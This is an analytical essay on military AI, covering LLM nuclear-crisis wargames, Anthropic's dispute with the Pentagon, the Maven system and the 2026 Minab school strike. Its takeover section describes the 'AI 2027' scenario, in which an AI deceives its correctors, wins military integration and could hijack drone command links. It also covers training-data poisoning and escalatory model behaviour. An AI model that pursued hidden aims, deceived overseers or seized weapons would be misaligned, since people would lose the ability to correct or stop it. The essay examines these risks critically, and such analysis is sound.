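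In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played each game, each leading a fictional nuclear power. Every pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a government's survival.

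On every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. There was a small chance that an accident would replace a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told that it was an accident.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for returning to the starting position, to 1,000 for full nuclear war. Scores of 125 or more meant nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. From 450, a side was using tactical nuclear weapons, and from 850 it was threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Each model took 14 sides in all, so Payne's percentages convert into these counts:

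| Model (14 sides each) | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened because accidents escalated the actions it had chosen, which scored 950 and 725. Payne nevertheless writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

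Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games in scenarios without a deadline and won six of its eight games in scenarios with one. Its median highest score rose from 175 to 900. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and four games is a very small sample. He could test the effect directly by running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

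The most quoted result is easy to misreport. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure correctly in its title. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, but a signal may involve no use of weapons, so it is wrong to report that "AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of games". The figure for weapons use is also alarming, since the table implies that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 16 or more of the 21 games. Payne's own summary, as relayed in Belshaw's *It's so over*, is that almost all the games reached that point.

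A language model that never recommends a concession leaves out options that a leader may need in a crisis. A model that becomes far more aggressive when someone mentions a deadline may give two officers opposite advice about the same facts. Armed forces should test for both behaviors before relying on such a model. Payne has published his code, so they could repeat his games with the models they plan to use.

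However, the models were playing leaders in a game that somebody had to win, and all their opponents were also models. A person asking a model for advice might request the case for a compromise or reject a reckless plan. Human players under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons more often than real leaders, who have to live with the results. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

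Payne's games give even less information about drones and target detectors. The language models received a written description of each crisis, with no images or radar returns to interpret, so the games can't be used to estimate a detector's rate of false alarms. A detector that labels a lorry as a missile launcher has misidentified an object, but it hasn't decided to escalate, and its output contains no concessions or threats. Even perfect accuracy in a detector wouldn't show that a language model used alongside it gave safe advice.

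"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but he said models already help to shape the discussions of human strategists. The resulting article, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), goes a little further than his evidence when it states that militaries already use AI for decision support and that research suggests "those systems" may escalate rapidly. Payne tested only language models, and not every decision-support system is one. People made a similar leap when they blamed Claude for an American strike in Iran.

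### Losing control of an AI and losing control of a weapon

People also raise the danger of losing control of a very capable AI when they argue about autonomous weapons. The best argument for connecting the two is that weapons that don't need soldiers would remove a human check on such an AI. An AI with goals its developers did not intend could do a lot of harm through computers, but it would currently need help from soldiers to use force. Soldiers can refuse an order, report it or switch a machine off.

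The takeover in *AI 2027* depends partly on this mechanism. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could still shut off its power and control the nuclear weapons. Instead, it wins trust and then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons. Despite their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop, they bring Agent-5 into the armed forces. Chinese AIs use the same argument in Beijing. Aschenbrenner describes a version with a person in charge, in which a dictator would no longer risk a coup because the robot army and police would be perfectly obedient.

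This is a serious argument because it holds even if the weapons are accurate, and accuracy would make matters worse. It also explains why a government might worry about autonomous weapons that had passed every target recognition test.

"Losing control" has two meanings in these debates. When an autonomous drone attacks a tractor that it has classified as a tank, its commander has lost control of the result. The classifier has no plan, doesn't hide its errors and cannot resist being switched off. Losing control of Agent-5, an AI system in the scenario "AI 2027", means that the system pursues its own aims and deceives the people who try to correct it. A long record of drones hitting the wrong vehicles would be almost no evidence that an AI system will behave this way. Better training images would reduce the drones' targeting errors but would do nothing to stop a system from pursuing its own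 aims or deceiving people.

Whether a hostile AI could use a weapon depends more on how people control the weapon than on its autonomy. If the AI took over the radio link to an armed drone steered by a pilot, it could use the drone even if the drone could not select targets itself. A loitering munition without a data link cannot take new orders after launch, so the AI would have to alter its software or mission file beforehand. A Phalanx gun that follows fixed rules on an isolated ship would be even less useful to the AI. An army worried about a takeover should therefore examine who can send commands and software updates to its weapons, including those that the Pentagon does not define as autonomous.

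The catastrophe in *AI 2027* could happen even in a world without autonomous weapons. By the time the AI attacks, it has captured the government and runs much of the economy. It kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Removing the drones would save some of the survivors, but the AI would still have enough power to release the pathogens. The argument for keeping soldiers in control of weapons is strongest for the earlier period, when people could still have shut the system down and that control might have mattered.

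All of this assumes that an AI would form such aims and conceal them, which a scenario cannot establish. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as senior American security officials and rehearsed how a government might respond. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but they don't measure how likely the crisis is.

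### Four competitions with very capable AI

In a RAND report on future warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) offer a better way to reason about how very capable AI would affect war. They suppose that human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck, then work out the effects on each of four competitions. They conclude that the US military should look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

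The first competition is between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a battle between 300 superb robotic fighters and 950 cheaper ones. Each superb fighter is nine times as lethal as a cheaper one. The RAND team used Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition in which a force's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The superb fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper ones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and win with about 304 left.

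This result is important because of the difference in price. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, partly because the robot needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training. At that ratio, 950 robots cost about as much as 202 J-20s, so a larger robotic force could be cheaper than a smaller crewed one. This supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that huge numbers of drones would matter, but the saving comes from removing the pilot and does not require superintelligence.

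The square law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the 950 arrived in two equal waves, then under the same equations the 300 superb fighters would defeat both and have about 200 aircraft left. Greater numbers are decisive only if the aircraft can get past jamming and reach the right place together while staying within range of fuel.

The RAND team reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Aschenbrenner on hiding and finding. They expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, and perhaps to thicken the fog of war. Their proposed "fog of war machines" would coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead and sometimes reveal real forces to confuse the enemy. An army could run such deceptions continuously, whereas in the past they often depended on a few talented amateurs.

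The RAND team argues partly from mathematics. Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most experts believe none exists. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because software often finds good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and a commander rarely needs a perfect one. The team's stronger argument is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have, and that the hider has some control over what the sensors receive.

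The same shortage of information explains why the team expects mission command to survive. Under this system, senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. The team does not expect even a brilliant AI to direct a whole war from headquarters, or swarms of drones to make all their own decisions. A unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other does not. AI can help both make better use of what they know, but jamming can still stop them from sharing it.

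In cyber operations, the RAND team thinks AI could eventually favour defenders. An attacker today needs only one flaw among millions of lines of code, so AI that wrote software with far fewer flaws would remove many opportunities for attack. *Deception and Detection*, an article in International Security, also argues that defenders gain more from AI automation than attackers. But armed forces will run old software for years, and the models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network could search that software for flaws now. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, but this protects them only if they also install the repairs. The RAND team adds that the defender's own AI becomes a target, since an enemy who took over an AI security monitor could access the entire network.

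## Claude, Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

On 27 February 2026, after a contract dispute, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the large language model Claude. The next morning the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Claude was already in the headlines, and many people asked whether it had selected the school. The military was using Claude through the Maven Smart System, which also contained software that finds objects in images and used lists of targets that people had compiled over decades. The question "Did AI cause the strike?" could refer to any of these.

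### The contract dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February.

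Trump's order followed a day later. At the same time, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could stop military suppliers from working with it (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). The Pentagon's 6 March removal order allowed up to 180 days, so Claude could stay in use well into the war.

Anthropic said it limited the use of its AI in weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Taken literally, the statement about weapons is too broad, because a loitering munition that finds tanks with an image classifier also uses AI, and some armed forces already rely on such weapons. The claim is much easier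 to defend if it is only about models like Claude.

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. In court, Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations, and the judges who sided with him wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This worry also applies to LLMs but not to tank classifiers, which can miss a tank but have no rules of conduct that could lead them to refuse a task. If an LLM refused, a headquarters that depended on it to read intelligence reports would have to manage without it.

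Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) quotes her in its headline. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

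Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

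The Pentagon has already replaced Claude, whatever the court decides. In September, officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) confirmed that the department had stopped using Claude, which had analysed intelligence through Maven.

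### Was anyone asking for such a weapon?

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that the quarrel was needless. He found Anthropic's position reasonable and objected mainly to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". He said nobody knew what the company meant by it, but everyone repeated it because it came from Anthropic.

The phrase is unclear in at least two ways. A loitering munition that searches for tanks is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but the officer who launches it chooses the time, the area and the type of target, so others might call it only partly autonomous. "Using Claude" for such a weapon is also unclear. Claude might pick the targets, help a programmer write the classifier, or plan how a lorry carries the munitions to the front. The weapon depends on an LLM's ability to recognise a tank only in the first case.

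Horowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right on the technical point that LLMs are not ready to run autonomous weapons. He doubts that a weapon with an LLM in it would pass the Pentagon's own review, even if engineers could build one. As far as he knew, the Pentagon hadn't asked for such a weapon, so Anthropic was worried about a request that might come later.

But a contract is the right place to deal with later requests. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" can't easily object when an official proposes something legal but technically reckless. Horowitz relies on the Pentagon's testing and the laws of war to stop such a proposal. When Schneider asked what would happen if the department ignored its own rules, Horowitz replied that this would be a reason to do no business with the Pentagon at all, and had little to do with autonomous weapons. His position is consistent, but a company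 may trust a customer in general and still want written terms covering one dangerous use.

Horowitz also complains that people mix up two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill, and the other is that it would make too many mistakes. Anthropic raised the second and, according to Horowitz, even said that autonomous weapons make sense in principle. Better models could remove that objection, but they wouldn't weaken the first.

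He himself worries most about senior leaders who know little about AI and put too much trust in the recommendations on a dashboard such as Maven. He adds that this danger doesn't necessarily depend on whether the software is an LLM.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was once part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran fenced the building off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the war, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. On the morning of 28 February, after bombs began to fall on Tehran, the staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Many pupils were still waiting when explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

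In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officers said this base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades, so the military would not have needed an image detector to find it. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. Albergotti writes that AI helps mainly with unknown or moving targets, and less with fixed sites that the military has already identified.

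The list was wrong about one building, which was a school. The outdated intelligence behind the coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings that Futurism relays from The New York Times. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery did not reach enough of the other staffs and agencies. The people who developed the targets did not know about it. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, also reports that others missed an analyst's note and that computer systems did not exchange information.

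The mistake could also have been found shortly before the attack. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers check each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares new satellite images with old ones. The school had new walls and a separate entrance, both visible from above. But a reviewer who saw only the current image would have had little reason to ask for a comparison, and nobody has established whether anyone did.

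The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who joined its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Hegseth then cut the office, which stopped its work updating the list. The cuts removed people whose job was to correct errors of this kind, though they did not create the error itself.

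In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that investigators had found flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Of these four causes, the headline mentions only AI.

The Pentagon had not published a final report by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the role of AI as unresolved. Lawmakers had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the department had also delayed a review of the intelligence. After an American missile killed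 ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. This time, most of what outsiders know about the investigation comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts agree about the outdated data but are much vaguer about AI, and nobody outside the government can check them against the documents.

### Why the death tolls differ

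Published death tolls range from 108 to 180, partly because they were reported at different times. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and warned that this was probably too low. Iranian state media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

The explosion left many bodies unrecognisable. Iran kept most foreign journalists out, shut down the internet and published no list of names. It also used the deaths in propaganda, so outsiders had reason to treat the official total with caution.

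Some reports also count only the children, so "at least 123 children" and "157 dead" can describe the same count. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, spent months searching public information and identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children and 34 adults, mostly school staff. The group's range for the total is 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press. This is the best estimate so far because it is based on identified individuals, and the figures of 175 and above fall outside it.

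### Maven layer by layer

Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain*, published in Artificial Bureaucracy in March 2026, is a good public description of Maven's design. He drew on Palantir's product demonstrations, conference talks and training material for soldiers, and he admits that a civilian can learn only so much from these sources. His account and other reports together suggest that the design has three layers.

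The oldest layer is perception-and-targeting AI, which handles detection and fusion. It produces what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called a "common operating picture" of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association. This layer contributed to strikes before Maven had a language model. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said afterwards that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", according to Airwars.

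The second layer organises the work. Before Maven, operators used eight or nine separate systems and copied information between them by hand. Maven puts everything on one screen, where three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. Each target then moves from left to right across columns that represent the stages of approval. The software ranks the available aircraft and munitions, an officer picks an option, and the system sends the package to a superior or on to execution. Albergotti compares it to a food delivery app that suggests what the user might want to hit. Some of the ranking may use machine learning, but moving an entry between columns doesn't need it.

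Palantir added the third layer in late 2024. In this layer, an LLM such as Claude can summarise forty pages of reports about a base in one paragraph, or turn an officer's question in ordinary language into a database search. People who told Albergotti about Palantir's ambitions said the company expects LLMs to do more of the planning in future, perhaps including targeting decisions, but that the models were not yet capable of this.

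The layers make a sentence like "Maven recommended the target" ambiguous. It could mean that a detector found the object in a photograph, that the workflow software moved an old entry to the top of the list, or that a language model found the place in a report and proposed it. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Since the base was probably on the list already, the workflow software moving up an old entry fits the other evidence best, but only Maven's records could confirm it.

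### Baker's argument

Baker thinks the public debate focused on the wrong technology. Within days of the strike, he writes, people were asking whether Claude had selected the school, and The New Yorker was asking whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders in combat. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI. Yet the software that finds targets and combines sensor data is older than LLMs, and the school was in a Defense Intelligence Agency database that nobody had updated since at least 2013. Baker argues that "artificial intelligence" had come to mean LLMs, so people asked about hallucination and alignment, questions poorly suited to targeting software.

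This reverses the habit that formed after 2017, when "military AI" made people think of an image recogniser in a drone. Baker explains the change with Morgan Ames's idea of a "charismatic" technology, one that draws attention and blame away from everything around it. Another, simpler reason is that the government had banned Claude the day before the strike, so reporters already had its name in mind.

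The strongest part of his case is a historical example of the same failure without machine learning. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, CIA analysts wanted to bomb a Yugoslav procurement office in Belgrade. They had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out the position from three outdated maps. The strike hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database did not show it. Several reviews approved the target because each relied on the one before. Jon Lindsay, who served as an intelligence officer in that war, calls this circular reporting.

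Baker argues more broadly that speed removes the people who would notice such errors. Under one goal for Maven, soldiers would make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each member of a team of 20. Baker writes that "nobody searched" for the school, and that at that pace "nobody was going to", although it appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

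However, that pace was a goal from army exercises. The 1,000 or so targets of the first day in Iran were spread over 24 hours. Even if only 20 people had handled them, working around the clock, one person could have spent about 29 minutes on each target, long enough for an internet search. Planners had probably prepared most of these targets well in advance, so the real figure may have been much higher. The building had also been on a target list for years, so haste on 28 February can't explain why the error survived so long, though it might explain why nobody caught it at the last moment.

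Baker cites better evidence from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe. British officers led some of the shifts in the coalition's air operations centre. They worked under stricter rules and took longer to approve attacks, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. This suggests that delay can protect people. But serious accidents are rare, so luck may partly explain the results of a few shifts. The stricter rules may also have ruled out the riskiest attacks, in which case the delay mattered less.

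Speed also matters when reviewers are careful. Suppose one in every 200 entries on a target list is out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one every two days on average. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit five a day, and may finish the list before anyone has studied the first mistake. Maven can therefore increase the number of wrong strikes even if every part of it works as designed.

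### What did Claude do?

Baker says that no language model in Maven detects targets, processes radar or matches weapons to targets. According to other reports, Claude has a larger role.

| Source | What Claude did | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Summarised documents and answered queries | Public demonstrations and training material |
| Albergotti | Scanned and summarised relevant documents | His reporting on how Maven works |
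| Futurism | Worked with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers | Sources of The New York Times |
| The Decoder | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day | Not specified |

The first two rows agree. The third could also be consistent with them, since a model can find points of interest by listing the places mentioned in intelligence reports, without looking at an image. The fourth contradicts Baker's account, and some other press reports, which say Claude helped rank the targets, also go beyond what he describes.

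The Decoder's number is open to doubt because it is close to the number of targets American forces struck that day. It would mean that Claude proposed nearly everything the United States hit, which is hard to reconcile with a target list that people had spent decades compiling. Somebody may have mistaken a count of strikes for a count of Claude's suggestions. Claude could also have "suggested" targets already on the list by retrieving them when an officer asked.

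The best evidence against Baker is an official's statement, reported by the journalist Katrina Manson, that language models made targeting about five times faster. That seems to contradict Baker's claim that the language model "was never what mattered about this system".

Suppose an analyst needs 100 minutes to prepare a target, and spends 80 of them reading reports and writing a summary. If an LLM did this part instantly, the whole task would take 20 minutes, a fivefold gain. If the LLM and a check of its answer took five minutes, the gain would be fourfold. If reading and writing took up only half the original time, even an instant model could at most double the speed. The official's fivefold figure is therefore plausible for the whole process only if reading and writing used to take up at least four fifths of the time. It would be easier to achieve if it referred to one step, or to the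 number of targets a headquarters can consider in a day.

Claude would not have had to choose a target in either case. Baker could be right about what each layer does and still underestimate the third layer. A model that only summarises documents could enable a headquarters to process five times as many targets.

Baker also writes that replacing one language model with another is often a simple change of configuration, and notes that the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI within hours of banning Claude. But replacing Claude took about seven months, from early March to early October. Much of that time may have gone on security approvals and testing. The delay still suggests that Claude had become a regular part of the work, because software that nobody depended on would have been easier to switch off.

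Claude could also have contributed to the error at Minab without inventing anything. If an officer had asked for a summary of the file on the compound, an accurate summary would have repeated that the building was a military facility. Like the reviewers of the Belgrade target, the officer might have taken this as a second confirmation, although it came from the same old database entry. No published evidence shows that this happened. Investigators could find out from Maven's records, if they include who opened the entry, what the screen displayed and whether anybody asked the model a question.

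### Blaming "AI" for the strike

Albergotti and his sources blame people for the error. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make it, because AI can take in far more information than a human-led system. Some AI could probably have caught the error. Image-comparison software might have flagged the new walls, and a language model with internet access might have found the school in a business directory. Both kinds of software were available to the US military on 28 February, but neither prevented the strike. A model's ability to find the error if asked is separate from what it contributed as the military actually used it.

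One way to test a proposed cause is to remove it and consider whether the strike would still have happened.

| Change | Would the missile still have been aimed at the school? |
|---|---|
| The analyst's discovery reaches the people who develop targets | Almost certainly not, because they remove known schools from the list |
| A reviewer compares old and new satellite images | Probably not, because the new walls and entrance were visible |
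| Maven has no language model | Probably yes, because the database already listed the building as military |
| Planners work without Maven | Unclear, because the slower process might or might not have included a better check |

The clearest cause, in the first row, has nothing to do with AI. Even correcting it might not have protected all the children, because the school stood beside a base that the United States intended to bomb during school hours.

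The reported "overreliance on AI" matters for the last row. Erfan writes that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take analysts hours. Whether this made the strike more likely depends on what the analysts did in those hours. If they only copied coordinates between eight or nine systems, Maven removed tedious work and perhaps some typing errors. But if they also looked at recent images and called colleagues in other agencies, the faster process removed a chance of discovering the school. Nobody has published a comparison of the old and new routines that would settle this.

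Some accounts did not address these questions. By 13 March, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) stated as fact that Maven's algorithmic recommendations had contributed to the attack. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. On 11 March, Central Command had declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had any role, because the investigation was still under way.

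"Human error" can be just as vague. Officials used the phrase to The New York Times while investigators were still examining the part played by AI models. EconoTimes reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but an officer who approves an entry from a faulty database makes a decision without causing the fault. Baker fears that calling the strike an "AI problem" lets the people responsible avoid blame. If "human error" comes to mean only a mistake by the last officer to approve the strike, the people who decided to cut the civilian protection office and left the database uncorrected for years could also avoid blame.

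The same problem affects judgements of the whole war. O'Connor (2026) blames AI in his headline, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but the former officials in his article say the systems largely did what they were programmed to do. US and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month, but nearly nine months after the war began they still had no clear victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The software was built to produce targets, and people had to judge whether destroying them would win the war.

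Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using more AI is a sensible remedy for old data, though it would be a strange one if AI in general had caused the strike. The new software needs to check recent images and outside sources, because it will confirm the same mistakes if it uses only the database that produced the original target.

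## Where general-purpose models and targeting systems now join

The Maven Smart System contains both object detectors and a language model. If most military software comes to combine the two, a sharp distinction between these kinds of AI could itself mislead. An inspector who tests the detectors and the language model separately may miss an error that passes between them.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, provides much of the case for this objection. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, she says militaries find and strike targets with "a series of different types of AI algorithms that are chained together", each with its own flaws. An error in one step can spread to the next, but steps can also check each other, for example when a radar return contradicts a photograph. To tell which is happening, an investigator still has to know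 what kind of software each part is and how it fails.

### Personal data and new points of attack

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about military uses of foundation models focused too much on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They say this drew attention away from surveillance and targeting, where AI was already in use and civilians' lives depended on it.

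As a result, one US rule did not cover the models armed forces were using. An executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that almost no model exceeded in 2024. A smaller model that a company had adapted to write targeting reports would have fallen far below it, because the order set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, regardless of the model's purpose.

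The paper first warns that commercial models can expose personal data. Developers train these models on text and pictures from the web, including details of people's jobs, families and movements. An enemy could question a model to recover some of these details and use them to choose targets, and no known method reliably removes them from a model.

The paper's own example suggests a somewhat different danger. Someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service, which found web pages about strangers in the street. A language model then worked out each stranger's name and job from the pages. The model didn't need to have memorised anything about these people, so removing personal data from its training would not have protected them. An army looking for an officer's home would similarly do better to buy location records and have a model search them than to rely on the model having memorised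 the address.

The second concern is that a commercial model gives an enemy new ways to attack. Anyone can publish web pages that may end up in its training data, and its answers are rated by people the army has never vetted. Khlaaf says in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026) that, by Anthropic's own account, altering about 250 documents can be enough to change a model's behavior. An army that trains a launcher detector on its own satellite images has much more control over its training data, although the enemy can still build decoys. Running a commercial model on a classified network keeps outsiders from querying it but does not remove faults planted in its training data.

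Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that armed forces may have to keep commercial models away from military systems altogether. They are less convincing when they use Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli targeting systems, as a precedent for the harm foundation models could do. They state that neither system is a foundation model, although the Belfer Center paper listed both among the applications foundation models had made possible. The precedent is relevant to errors caused by unreliable personal data, since any software that uses such data to pick out people will pick out some of the wrong ones. But we can't use the two systems' error rates to estimate how often a language model would do so.

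### The figure of 50% accuracy

Khlaaf has used similar accuracy figures for different kinds of AI. The first figure appeared in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology*, a collection of expert comments by Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | "often" 50% | Generative AI, including language models |
| 18 March | As low as 30% in some situations and 50% on average | Maven |
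| 13 August | 30% to 60% | AI that speeds up military operations |

She named no source in the first case. In the second, she cited an investigation from two years earlier, probably Bloomberg's 2024 report on Maven. The date fits, and the 30% is close to the reported accuracy in bad weather. But Bloomberg's overall figure was about 60%, and it measured how well software identified objects in images. It therefore doesn't support an average of 50% for Maven, or any figure for language models, whose accuracy varies widely by task.

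Khlaaf also told PBS that 50% is "not far from flipping a coin". That comparison holds only when there are two equally likely answers. Random guessing among 20 types of vehicle would be right 5% of the time, so 50% would be ten times better than chance, though still much too low for an attack that nobody checked.

The mix-up is surprising because in the same interview she clearly explains the difference between older models built for one military task and the language models now joining them. Her argument about surprise has a similar problem. She writes that generative AI cannot handle new situations in the fog of war. Missy Cummings made nearly the same argument about AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a collection introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. Cummings's main example was an image recogniser that labelled ordinary road vehicles in unusual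 poses as a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled, which was good evidence about image recognisers. Language models have since taken over a computer network that was new to them and proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it is no longer plausible that they are generally unable to cope with novelty. They may still fail at particular unfamiliar tasks, such as understanding a local dialect.

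### Four joining points

General-purpose models can join a targeting system in at least four places, and the evidence for each is at a different stage.

| What the model does | Public evidence | An error it could introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Reads images | Tests on civilian pictures | It describes a fuel tanker as a missile launcher |
| Searches and summarises intelligence | In military use | It mistranslates a word and puts a person on a target list |
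| Turns orders into drone commands | Company proposals | It sends the drones to the wrong village |
| Writes software for targeting | Use by an Iran-linked group | It leaves a fault in a program that later runs without it |

**Reading images.** An officer could give a general-purpose model two satellite photographs and ask what had changed, even if no one had trained the model to recognise particular objects. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that studies satellite imagery, describes models that handle both text and images as a recent addition to older computer vision. But Pierson also reports that American analysts still do most of this work by hand, even where object detectors are mature.

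Public accounts often leave out which kind of AI was involved. For example, OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) describes companies that used "AI" on satellite and public data to reveal American troop and equipment movements. Detectors might have found aircraft, a language model might have written the reports, or one model might have done both.

Searching and summarising is the best-established link between general-purpose models and targeting systems. In 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA system that wrote annotated summaries of public information and answered questions about them (Fortune, 2024). Claude later did similar work on military intelligence inside Maven.

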